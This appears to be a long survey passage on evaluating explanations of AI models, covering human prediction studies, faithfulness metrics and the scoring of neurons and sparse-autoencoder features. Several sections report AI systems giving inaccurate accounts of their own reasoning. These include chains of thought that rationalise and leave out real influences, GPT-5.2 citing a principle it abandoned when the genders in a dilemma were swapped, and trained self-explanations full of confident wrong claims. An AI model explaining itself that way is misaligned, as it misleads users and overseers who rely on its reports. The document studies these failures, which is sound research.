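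Two tests measure whether explanations help students predict a network's outputs. In the forward test, students study 16 examples with the network's outputs and then predict its outputs for new cases. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the new cases again. In the counterfactual test, students see an input and its output and predict the network's output for an altered version of the input, once without an explanation of the original output and once with one.

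Hase and Bansal compared five kinds of explanation. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one input. Anchor gives a condition under which the output will probably stay the same. The Prototype method uses its own network and shows a similar stored example. Decision Boundary shows a series of edits that would change the output, and Composite combines the other four.

Without explanations, students' predictions were correct about 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and Prototype raised accuracy on counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (about 1 to 18). Hase and Bansal could not distinguish any other effect from zero. They made 20 overlapping comparisons, so on average one would pass the usual 5% threshold even if no explanation helped. The intervals are also wide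 enough to include useful effects, so the study is weak evidence against the other methods.

One of the failures shows that people need an explanation that applies to the altered input. The network had classified a review that called a film "bittersweet" as positive, and Anchor gave the presence of that word as the condition. In the altered version, "bittersweet" became "teary", among other changes, and the output became negative. The explanation covered only reviews containing "bittersweet", so it did not help students with the altered one. After seeing the various explanations, students got this case right in 7 of 13 responses.

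Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger study of image classifiers. They tested six attribution methods, which produce maps of the parts of an image that matter most to the output. Their score compares people who trained with these maps to people who trained without them:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\Pr\left[\psi^{(K)}(x)=f(x)\right]}{\Pr\left[\psi^{(0)}(x)=f(x)\right]}.$$

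Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output for a new image, $\psi^{(K)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied $K$ images with explanations, and $\psi^{(0)}(x)$ is the prediction of a person who studied the same images without explanations. A score of 1 means the explanations made no difference.

Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, or about 30 per condition. Each person completed three rounds, each with five training images and seven test images. The test images never came with explanations. A control group saw maps that marked whatever stood out visually in an image and were unrelated to the classifier.

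In the first task, a network told huskies from wolves by relying on the background, such as snow. In the second, a network told apart the leaves of two plant families, which lay people cannot easily do. The third used two species of fox that the network often confused. For two of the six methods, the table gives accuracy in the last round and the Utility score combined over all three rounds.

| | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
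|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without explanations | 62.9% | 78.6% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy with unrelated maps | 61.4% | 80.2% | 48.5% |
| Accuracy with Grad-CAM | 84.1% | 82.4% | 54.1% |
| Accuracy with SmoothGrad | 78.0% | 86.3% | 61.4% |
| Utility of Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Utility of SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |

Colin and colleagues describe the effect of the conditions as medium for the dogs ($\eta^2 = 0.089$, where $\eta^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that the conditions account for) and small for the leaves ($\eta^2 = 0.042$). They found no significant effect for the foxes. SmoothGrad was the only method significantly better than no explanation on both the dog and leaf tasks.

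The Utility scores are not comparable between tasks, however. People did so well on the leaves without explanations that someone who predicted every leaf correctly would have scored only about 1.33, slightly less than Grad-CAM achieved on the dogs. (Normalised scores, which divide the gain by the room for improvement, are meant to deal with this.)

The result for the foxes may have occurred because a map can show that the network relies on the ears, but not whether it responds to pointed ears or round ones. In support of this, Colin and colleagues found that explanations helped less when the highlighted regions looked alike in the two classes. The pattern is plausible, but it comes from three tasks that also differed in other ways.

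Language models can explain themselves in words, which ought to avoid that limitation. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 volunteers to predict how GPT-4, a language model from 2023, would answer yes-or-no follow-up questions. The volunteers made predictions first from the original question and GPT-4's answer alone, then with its explanation as well. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5.

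Hong and Roth conclude that explanations help people anticipate the model. Their human data support this only weakly, since a gain of two points on about 700 predictions per phase could easily be chance. The change also ranged from a loss of two points to a gain of six, depending on how they had produced the follow-up questions. The rise in confidence is much clearer. According to the volunteers' written reasons, some explanations helped by stating a criterion that GPT-4 went on to apply. In another case, an explanation that compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs led a volunteer to abandon a correct prediction.

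### Prediction without understanding

Colin and colleagues hold that people understand a model's rules if they can use those rules to predict its output. They draw on psychological research that treats explanations as a way to learn things that apply to new cases. Prediction is at least a better test than asking people whether an explanation is good. In Hase and Bansal's study, students rated the Composite explanations among the best, but these did not clearly improve their predictions. A student's rating of an explanation also did not indicate whether the student would get the case right.

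But people can often predict a model without knowing anything about it, simply by solving the same problem themselves. Suppose that a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly with probability $r$, a person does so with probability $a$, and their mistakes are independent. They will give the same answer with probability

$$ra + (1-r)(1-a).$$

If the person and the model are each right 90% of the time, the person will predict 82% of the model's answers without having seen any of its outputs. If the test contains equal numbers of correct and incorrect model outputs, then $r = 1/2$ and the person will predict 50% of the answers, however good they are at the task. Hase and Bansal balanced their test cases this way, and Colin and colleagues did so for the dogs and foxes.

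Even on a balanced test, people may predict some of the model's errors only because the same cases fool them. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) found that language models used in place of people could score above 70% on some balanced tests without explanations or examples. A study therefore needs a baseline in which people make the same predictions without explanations. Hase and Bansal, and Hong and Roth, tested the same people first without explanations and then with them, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Colin and colleagues object to this order for that reason and used separate groups, which requires more participants.

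Balancing also changes the input distribution. Suppose a loan officer predicts 95% of a model's correct outputs but only 45% of its errors. She scores 70% on a balanced test, with equal numbers of each. In ordinary use, if the model is right 95% of the time, she will predict about 92.5% of its outputs. Neither figure shows that she foresees fewer than half of the errors, so it would be better to report her accuracy on correct and incorrect outputs separately.

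A person can also predict by calculation alone. Anyone with a network's parameters, a calculator and unlimited time can work out every output, so without a time limit every model would be perfectly simulatable. Students may have done some of this in an earlier experiment by Muggleton and colleagues, in which 78 students answered questions about four programs defining family relations, some of them disguised with meaningless labels, and had to name each relation. They could work at their own pace with the program in view, although the definition of comprehensibility requires people to study the program briefly and then answer without seeing it. For the program that defined "great-grandparent", 18 students gave a wrong name but still averaged 5.78 out of 7 on the questions, compared with 6.76 for those who named it correctly. Some of the wrong names, such as "great-grandson", were near misses,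 but people can still apply rules fairly well with a mistaken idea of what the rules define.

A time limit makes this kind of calculation harder. With a minute per case, the loan officer can follow one path through the depth-12 tree, but with ten seconds she would need to know something more general about the tree. A short limit also penalises slow readers and rewards rules of thumb. Taking the model away after a period of study has a different drawback, since it tests memory. Some of Hase and Bansal's students struggled to remember what they had learned, and Colin and colleagues let people look back at the training images to avoid this problem. Measuring accuracy at several time limits would show how much it depends on slow calculation.

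Even with these repairs, people may learn how a model behaves without learning how it works. People who studied 15 leaves without explanations later predicted the network's output correctly 79% of the time, though they had seen nothing of its internals. If explanations raise that figure, they have given people usable information about the outputs, which is evidence of explainability. The increase is much weaker evidence of interpretability, because people could have learned a reliable rule about the outputs that matches nothing in the network's structure.

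### Understanding without prediction

People can also understand a model and predict it badly. The 10,000-input linear model with equal coefficients just checks whether more inputs are 1 than −1, and someone who knows this understands the model completely. But given a minute and a printed list of 5,050 ones and 4,950 minus ones, that person could do little better than guess the output.

Something similar may have happened with the visible eight-input model of apartment prices. The model has a simple form, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues described it to participants in plain English, but predicting a price meant multiplying and adding eight terms. Arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because people who saw no coefficients predicted the model's outputs better. Presumably they guessed from the prices they had already seen, while people who saw the coefficients attempted a calculation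 they could not finish accurately.

A person can also understand part of a model without predicting its outputs any better. For example, a participant may learn that a network responds to a fox's ears, but not which ear shape it responds to, and still predict no better than before. A low prediction score is therefore poor evidence that someone has understood nothing.

Prediction tests can reduce the need for mental arithmetic by giving people a calculator or by asking questions that need little calculation, such as whether the output will rise if one input rises, or what sort of case the model will get wrong. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues answered the last of these questions themselves when they designed their experiments. They saw from the coefficient for bathrooms that the model would overprice a small apartment with too many bathrooms, so they included one as a test case. Participants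 could see the same coefficient and use it to predict the model's prices for ordinary apartments, but most needed a warning before they made much use of it on the unusual one.

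## How is an explanation of a single output scored?

An explanation can help people predict a model's outputs and still give the wrong reason for them. For example, the bank cited an applicant's debts when its model had rejected her for her postal code. If such debts and that postal code usually go together, someone who believes the bank will still predict most rejections correctly. Many researchers therefore compare explanations with the model directly, using tests that need no human participants and can cover thousands of outputs.

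Most of these tests are meant to measure how faithful an explanation is to the model's computation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility (how coherent and convincing readers find an explanation) and utility (how much it helps them reach a goal). Nobody has a list of a model's true reasons to check an explanation against, so every score relies on indirect evidence of faithfulness.

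### Kinds of explanation

An attribution gives each input a number for its importance to the output. Most authors call this a "feature attribution", using "feature" to mean an input. LIME takes these numbers from its local linear model. SHAP divides the output among the inputs using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for sharing out a team's winnings. Gradient methods measure how fast the output changes as each input changes. A highlight picks out a few inputs, often those with the highest attributions, without giving their numbers.

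Some methods score pairs of words or phrases because scores for single words can miss connections the model made between them. In Sun's example, a model checks a claim about the Rodney King riots against a passage of evidence. Highlighting "Rodney" doesn't show that the model matched the name in the claim with the same name in the evidence.

A concept explanation describes the activations behind an output in terms people would recognise. When Poché and colleagues tested methods on a network that infers occupations from biographies, one method linked the output "dentist" to a concept described by words such as "dentistry" and "teeth".

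Language models can also explain their own answers in prose. They may justify an answer after giving it, or reason step by step before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought. The answer can depend on this chain, but Sun warns that even a plausible chain may be a rationalisation that leaves out what influenced the answer.

### Deleting inputs

If a highlight contains the words that mattered, removing them should change the output, and keeping only those words should preserve it. DeYoung and colleagues turned these ideas into two scores, which Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare with others. In symbols,

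$$\text{comprehensiveness} = s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R}), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = s(x)-s(x^{R}),$$

where $s(x)$ is the model's probability for its original output, $R$ is the set of highlighted words, $x^{\setminus R}$ is the text without them, and $x^{R}$ is the text with nothing else. A good highlight has high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency.

The two scores can disagree even for a simple model. Suppose a spam filter adds 0.6 to a message's spam score if it contains "prize", "winner" or both, and 0.3 if it contains "click". A message with all three words scores 0.9.

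| Highlight | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "prize" | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| "click" | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 |

"Prize" scores higher on sufficiency because it contributes more on its own, but "click" scores higher on comprehensiveness because the filter still works without "prize" as long as "winner" is there.

Shanklin and colleagues show that each of these scores can also conflict with a third, infidelity, which tests the numbers in an attribution:

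$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\left[\left(\phi^\top I-[s(x)-s(x-I)]\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is a random change to the inputs. Infidelity is the average squared error when the attributions are used to predict how that change affects the score. For the linear model with 10,000 inputs from the first section, a list of all the coefficients has an infidelity of zero, the best possible value. No applicant could use a list that long, so infidelity measures whether an explanation is correct but not whether it is usable.

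Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" does not fully specify a requirement, and that evaluators must first decide what an explanation claims. A lender's notice might mean that the listed reasons were enough for a refusal, or that the applicant would have been approved without them. The first reading suggests a test like sufficiency, and the second a test like comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues also examined a US bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons and found that the legal setting justified some of the procedure's choices but left others open.

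A highlight's scores also depend on how many inputs it includes. Deletion and insertion curves, which *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) attributes to Petsiuk and colleagues, avoid the need to choose that number. For a deletion curve, one removes the inputs from most to least important and plots the model's score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, so the area under the curve is small. An insertion curve starts from an uninformative input and adds the most important inputs first, so a good ranking gives a large area. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the deletion area from the insertion area. It sets deleted pixels to zero but starts insertion from a blurred image, and it notes that the results can be sensitive to such settings.

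An image with blacked-out patches is also unlike anything in the model's training data. The model's output may change because the patches hide important information or because the image is unfamiliar, and *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) points out that the test cannot separate these two causes. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that scores on such inputs partly reflect chance factors such as the model's random initial weights. They propose changing how the model is trained, which doesn't help explain a model already in use.

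Another remedy, ROAR ("remove and retrain"), removes the most important inputs from the training data as well, trains a new model, and measures how much accuracy it loses. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) criticizes ROAR for the amount of computation retraining requires. ROAR also tests a different model from the one that needs explaining. If a spam filter relied only on "prize", a new filter trained without that word could rely on "winner" instead and lose almost no accuracy. A correct explanation of the original filter would then look wrong.

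Deletion scores are also a poor way to compare the explainability of different models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) notes that they favour models which depend on only a few inputs. If a classifier averages evidence from many flowers in a picture, deleting one flower barely changes its output, however accurate the explanation is.

### Explanations as rules

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, avoid altered inputs altogether. They treat the explanation of an output as a property of the input, such as "contains a zebra", and check whether the model treats other inputs with that property in the same way. They define two scores:

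$$m^c(x)=\Pr\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x')=e(x)\right],$$
$$m^s(x)=\Pr\left[f(x')=f(x)\mid e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\right].$$

Here $f$ is the model, $e(x)$ is the explanation of its output for $x$, and $x'$ is another input from the same distribution. The first score, consistency, covers inputs that received the same explanation as $x$. The second, sufficiency, covers all inputs that the explanation fits, even if they received a different one. It is unrelated to the deletion score of the same name, and a higher value is better.

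Suppose a model classifies landscapes, and 100 pictures receive the explanation "contains a zebra". The model labels 90 of them savannah and 10 grassland. Each savannah picture has a consistency of 0.9 and each grassland picture 0.1, for an average of 0.82. Suppose 50 more pictures also contain zebras, but the model labels them farmland and the explanation for each is "contains a fence". For a savannah picture explained by its zebra, sufficiency is 90/150, or 0.6.

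Dasgupta and colleagues tested four kinds of highlight on a linear model that classified film reviews as positive or negative.

| Highlight | Estimated consistency | Estimated sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Word with the largest coefficient | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Anchor | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| First word of the review | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Every word of the review | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The first three rows are ranked sensibly, but the last row is wrong. No two reviews have exactly the same words, so highlighting every word has a true consistency and sufficiency of 1. The estimate is 0 because the method gives a zero to any explanation that applies to only one input. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that some explanations cannot be verified in this way. Two explanation methods can agree on every finite sample even though one has a true score of 1 and the other 0.5.

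SHAP has the same problem. Its attributions add up to the output minus a fixed constant, so inputs with identical attributions must have the same output, and its consistency is provably perfect. But exact attributions hardly ever repeat, so on a dataset of people's incomes the estimated consistency was 0.02. It rose to 0.95 only after coarse rounding, and that figure describes the rounded attributions, which are a different explanation.

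An explanation can be perfectly consistent without giving any reason for the output, because consistency measures whether a reader can recover the output from the explanation. SHAP gets a perfect score, but so would a method that always credited the whole output to the first input, since that one number equals the output.

Both scores depend on the input distribution. When Dasgupta and colleagues split the income data into two populations with different proportions of high earners, Anchor had the highest consistency in one (0.934) and SHAP in the other (0.885).

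### Predicting a language model from its own explanation

A prose justification is harder to test because it doesn't single out parts of the input that could be deleted. One test inserts a word that changes the answer and checks whether the explanation mentions it. Another adds a hint, such as a suggested answer, and checks whether the explanation cites it as a reason for the answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) objects that newer models are less often misled by such hints, so the tests detect fewer failures even if the explanations haven't improved.

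Their alternative is to measure how much an explanation helps with prediction. A model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question, the answer and a counterfactual question, and predicts how the first model will answer the counterfactual. It does this once without the explanation and once with it. If $A_0$ and $A_1$ are its accuracies without and with explanations, the normalised simulatability gain is

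$$\text{NSG}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}.$$

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.78, the gain is 0.08/0.30, or about 0.27. A rise of the same size, from 0.90 to 0.98, gives 0.8 because it removes most of the remaining errors. But when the baseline is high, a few lucky predictions can change the gain a lot.

Mayne and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, employees who quit, and moral dilemmas. A typical question gives a patient's age, type of chest pain and other attributes, and asks whether he has heart disease. The counterfactual is a real case from the same dataset that differs in at most two attributes. The researchers tested 18 models on 7,000 question pairs and averaged the results of five predictors.

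Explanations raised prediction accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, which corresponds to normalised gains of 11.0% to 36.5%. Some of the remaining errors were unavoidable, because a model that gives different answers to the same question can't be fully predicted. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that always predicted the model's most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of only 77.8%, compared with 35.6% using the model's explanations.

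An average gain can hide explanations that make predictions worse. In the worked example, eight more predictions out of 100 are correct, but the explanations may have corrected 14 and made six wrong. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five predictors to the wrong answer. In the ten models for which they list figures, 5.8% to 15.1% of explanations were highly misleading, and the two smallest models had the highest shares. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, on the stated principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it swerved and killed the men.

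Mayne and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained anything specific to the model by replacing them with explanations from other families' models that had given the same answer. A model's own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain, even when the other models were stronger. The researchers interpret this as evidence that models have privileged access to information about themselves.

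The advantage appears to be real, but the substitutes retained 88% to 95% of the gain, so most of the useful information was available to any capable model that agreed with the answer. The rest doesn't require introspection either, because a model that treats age as important when diagnosing a patient will probably do the same when asked to justify the diagnosis, even if it doesn't inspect its earlier computation.

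*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several kinds of explanation on one task. Three language models answered questions about a passage, and GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how much each kind of explanation raised the share of exactly correct predictions, from the model with the smallest gain to the one with the largest.

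| Explanation | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Sentence with the highest attribution | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Word with the highest attribution | −1.1 to 0.6 |

Much of the benefit from a chain of thought again came from information about the task. Llama-3-8B's reasoning improved predictions of that model's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other models' answers by 18.2 points on average.

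### Predictors that ignore the explanation

Poché and colleagues found that explanations have less effect when the predictor can solve the task itself. Their predictors, called simulators, studied examples of a text classifier's outputs, with or without explanations, and then predicted its outputs for new texts. Concept and attribution explanations produced statistically significant but small gains for the main simulator. The results were similar for two other simulators but reversed for a fourth, Llama-3.1-8B.

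On one set of film reviews, the simulators' predictions matched the correct label almost every time, whatever explanations they were given. Half of the test cases were classifier errors, so a simulator that was modelling the classifier should often have predicted the wrong label. The quality of the explanation also made little difference. For a classifier that told dentists, physicians and surgeons apart, one concept method described dentists with words like "teeth" and another with words like "professor" and "scholarship", but both led to the same average accuracy, 71.2%.

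An explanation can score well by revealing the output even when the class names are replaced with labels such as "Class 0", which is meant to make the simulator learn from the examples and explanations. Poché and colleagues tested this with a deliberately uninformative baseline, in which the "concept" behind each output is just the name of the class. The baseline outperformed all the real concept methods because it told the simulator that Class 0 meant "surgeon", although it explained nothing about how the classifier recognises surgeons. The attribution that credits everything to the first input does well for the same reason.

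Neither flaw carries over directly to Mayne and colleagues' results. Their predictor sees the original answer in both conditions, so an explanation that merely repeats it should add nothing, and subtracting the baseline removes what the predictor could work out without the explanation. But an explanation may help the predictor solve the counterfactual question, for example by pointing out that a symptom is serious. The predictor will then do better whether or not the model relied on that symptom. The large gains from other models' explanations suggest that this happened often.

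### Behaviour outside fixed tasks

Questions with two possible answers and a short list of attributes are unusually easy to explain. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) looked for unexpected behaviour in open-ended responses, mostly to prompts from real conversations. An AI agent then edited the prompts to find out what caused each behaviour. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. After the agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in only one of 30.

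These experiments provide questions with known answers. A predictor reads the original conversation and a proposed edit, then estimates the probability that the edit will change the behaviour. An edit counts as effective if it changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if the change was no more than 15 points. The ineffective edits are not obviously ineffective, because the investigating agent had thought each one worth testing.

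Karvonen and colleagues let the predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, consult three tools that describe a model's activations in words, including a sparse autoencoder, and treated the descriptions as explanations. None of the tools improved predictions over those made from the conversation alone, and the same was true for two other predictors. The descriptions usually included both what the edit would change and the behaviour, but almost never a statement that one caused the other. For the tool the researchers examined most closely, explicit causal statements appeared for only 0.6% of the effective edits.

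They also trained models to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour. These explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong, so they misled strong simulators, although they helped weak ones.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies tested different kinds of explanation, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Mayne and colleagues tested models' ordinary explanations of their own answers. Poché and colleagues tested concepts, attributions and written rationales, and Karvonen and colleagues tested descriptions of activations and specially trained explanations. But even if the explanations had been equally good, the differences in task, counterfactuals and predictor could probably have produced the pattern.

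The task alone makes a big difference. With the same models and predictors, Mayne and colleagues' average gain was 42.8% on diabetes cases and 6.0% on moral dilemmas. Their counterfactuals also suit explanations well. For example, if a model's explanation is that it relied on a patient's age, and the next patient differs only in age, the explanation bears directly on the prediction. By contrast, Poché and colleagues' simulators had to generalise from a few examples to unrelated texts. In Karvonen and colleagues' conversations, the cause of the behaviour could be anything in a long prompt, and they had chosen the behaviour because it was unexpected.

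The score also depends on the predictor. In Hong and Roth's earlier study of yes-or-no questions, models' explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The predictors could decline to guess, and without explanations the weaker one was right only 40.5% of the time on one type of question, which is worse than chance. Part of its gain may therefore reflect a greater willingness to answer. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their predictors were not the most capable available, but they reached the same conclusion when they varied the set of predictors, so weak predictors are unlikely to fully account for their result.

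None of these studies gave the same explanations to the same predictors on both tabular cases and open-ended conversations. So far, then, a normalised gain of 30% describes a model's explanations only for the task, counterfactuals and predictors tested. The same model may not explain its behaviour equally well in conversation.

### What output scores show about the internals

Apart from ROAR, which retrains the model, all the scores in this section depend only on the model's outputs. Suppose a neural network is trained to match the decision tree of depth 12 on every possible input. An explanation would get the same deletion score, consistency and simulatability gain for both models, although the tree applies 12 tests in order and the network multiplies and adds thousands of numbers. Mayne and colleagues describe a normalised gain of 1 as perfectly faithful, but faithfulness here means that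 the explanation matches the model's computation, and a gain of 1 doesn't show that.

Karvonen and colleagues' results also give reason to doubt that models report on their internals. They trained two models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their own behaviour, and then trained each on the same data about the other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. If either could consult its own internal state, it should have predicted itself better than the other model did. This weakens the case for privileged access, but it doesn't refute Mayne and colleagues' finding, which concerns explanations that models write without such training.

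Sun reports that critics have similar doubts about tests that alter the input and check whether the explanation mentions the change. They argue that such tests measure only whether a model's answers and explanations agree. In her own experiments, training a model to do better on one test of its chains of thought did not consistently improve its results on others, so the tests probably measure different things.

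Some researchers intervene inside the network instead. One method makes a model unlearn the information in a single step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes, which would suggest the model had used that information. But Sun cites later work in which unlearning irrelevant or scrambled text also changed the scores substantially, so a changed answer may be a side effect of the unlearning.

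## How is the interpretability of one internal part scored?

Output scores can't distinguish the depth-12 tree from a network that copies it, so researchers also look inside models, usually at one part at a time. They used to do this by hand. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers in the mid-2010s inspected individual neurons in language networks and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. Modern networks have too many parts to inspect by hand, so most newer scores automate some of the work. They typically measure how well an observer can predict when a part will be active, given a label, a description or a set of examples.

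### Why one neuron can have several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as legal text and DNA sequences. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) takes as its starting point. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more properties than it has neurons by giving each property its own pattern of activations across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this causes little confusion as long as only a few properties are present at once.

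Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents three properties. French text produces the activations (1, 0), legal text produces (0, 1) and a DNA sequence produces (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron is active for both French text and DNA, so no single label fits it. The activations (0.7, 0.7) could also come from a text that is somewhat French and somewhat legal. But if all three properties are rare, an input is more likely to have one of them than two, so DNA is the better guess.

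A sparse autoencoder makes the same kind of guess on a large scale. It approximates the activations $x$ of a layer as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j d_j,$$

where each $d_j$ is the pattern for one feature, $z_j \ge 0$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the $z_j$ from $x$, and the other half, the decoder, holds the patterns. In the traditional design, training minimises

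$$\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_j z_j,$$

so it rewards accurate reconstructions that use little total feature activity. In the example, describing (0.7, 0.7) as DNA takes one feature with an activity of 1, while describing it as French and legal takes two features with a total activity of 1.4. The penalty therefore favours DNA. For one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders with 73,728 features, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time.

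Polysemantic neurons can have causes other than superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a 2024 post by L. Chan, gives three. In one, the network represents no more properties than it has neurons, but the patterns representing those properties do not line up with individual neurons. Arora and colleagues found that neurons can be as sparse a basis as autoencoder features. Both points are reasons not to assume that the features are always the better unit.

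An autoencoder also may not find the properties that the network represents. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial activations built from 3,200 known patterns across 100 dimensions. As in real networks, some patterns were much more common than others. Four autoencoder designs each accounted for about 71% of the variance in the activations, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the patterns and the best recovered 43%. The autoencoders found almost none of the rare patterns. The features in a real autoencoder are therefore only candidates for the properties that the network represents, and each needs to be tested.

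### Overlap with labelled concepts

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, scores the units of image networks. A unit here is usually a channel, which produces a map of how active it is at each place in an image. The method needs a collection of images in which people have marked the pixels that show each of many concepts. If $A$ is the set of pixels where the unit is strongly active and $C$ is the set that people labelled with a concept, the overlap is

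$$\frac{|A\cap C|}{|A\cup C|}.$$

Suppose a unit is strongly active on 1,000 pixels, people have labelled 1,500 pixels as "dog", and 500 pixels are in both sets. The two sets together cover 2,000 pixels, so the overlap is 500/2,000, or 0.25. The unit's label is the concept with the highest overlap.

This score only covers concepts that somebody has labelled. If the labels include "dog" but not noses, a unit that responds precisely to dogs' noses would have a low overlap with "dog" and look uninterpretable, even though most people could see what it does.

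### Matching images to units

People can also judge units without a list of concepts. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed participants nine images that strongly activate a unit and nine that activate it least. Participants then saw two new images and picked the one they thought activates the unit more. A unit's score is the share of correct answers, and guessing gives 50%. This is a simulatability test in which people predict the behavior of one unit instead of the whole model.

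Zimmermann and colleagues recruited more than 1,900 people online and tested 767 units, chosen at random from nine image models. About 30 people saw each unit. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and their training sets from one million to 400 million images. With real photographs as examples, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every model. No model was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then nearly ten years old, and the newest designs did slightly worse. Synthetic images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible helped people less than photographs did.

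The 80% figure comes from an easy version of the task, where the two new images were among the most and least activating in the whole dataset. When the researchers used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, accuracy fell sharply, and with synthetic examples it was close to guessing. They tested only two of the models this way, but the result suggests that people had learned what causes a unit's extreme activations and knew much less about its behaviour on other images. Units that were easy to interpret in the easy version were not always easy to interpret in the harder ones.

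Zimmermann and colleagues also tested whether units that are active on fewer images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relationship. This is a reason not to treat sparse activity as a sign of clear meaning, although the study covered ordinary units, not autoencoder features.

Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that testing people to score all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000, so they published their data to help others build an automated score. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) offers several automated scores. It uses another model to turn the images that activate a unit into numerical representations of their meaning. A clarity score then measures how obvious the images' common theme is, and a polysemanticity score measures whether they fall into several distinct themes. The paper also reports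 user studies that checked how well these scores match human perception.

### Descriptions written by language models

For language models, the most common scores test written descriptions. In a method that Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2023, one language model sees passages that activate a neuron and writes a description such as "words about deadlines". Another model, the simulator, reads only the description and predicts the neuron's activation at every token of other passages. The score is the correlation between the true activations $a_t$ and the predictions $\hat{a}_t$:

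$$r=\frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})(\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t-\bar{\hat{a}})^2}},$$

where bars denote averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the neuron, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship to it.

Early scores were low. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.160 for the GPT-4 predictions that OpenAI published for 400 neurons from GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. One likely reason is that many of these neurons are polysemantic, so a short description covers only some of the text that activates them.

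Predicting an activation for every token is also slow. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes two faster tests that Gonçalo Paulo and colleagues introduced in 2024. In the detection test, a language model reads a description of a feature and picks out the passages that activate it. In the fuzzing test, the model sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens activate the feature.

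Two more recent scores are accuracies on tests where guessing gives 50%, so neither is comparable with a correlation of 0.160. In Korznikov and colleagues' detection test, descriptions of ordinary autoencoder features led to the right answer 90% of the time. On Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of features, Chen found an average accuracy of 83.8% for fuzzing tests of 500 features, nearly all of them run in 2025. Chen also cites a 2026 study by van der Ben and colleagues in which the choice of text and examples affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did.

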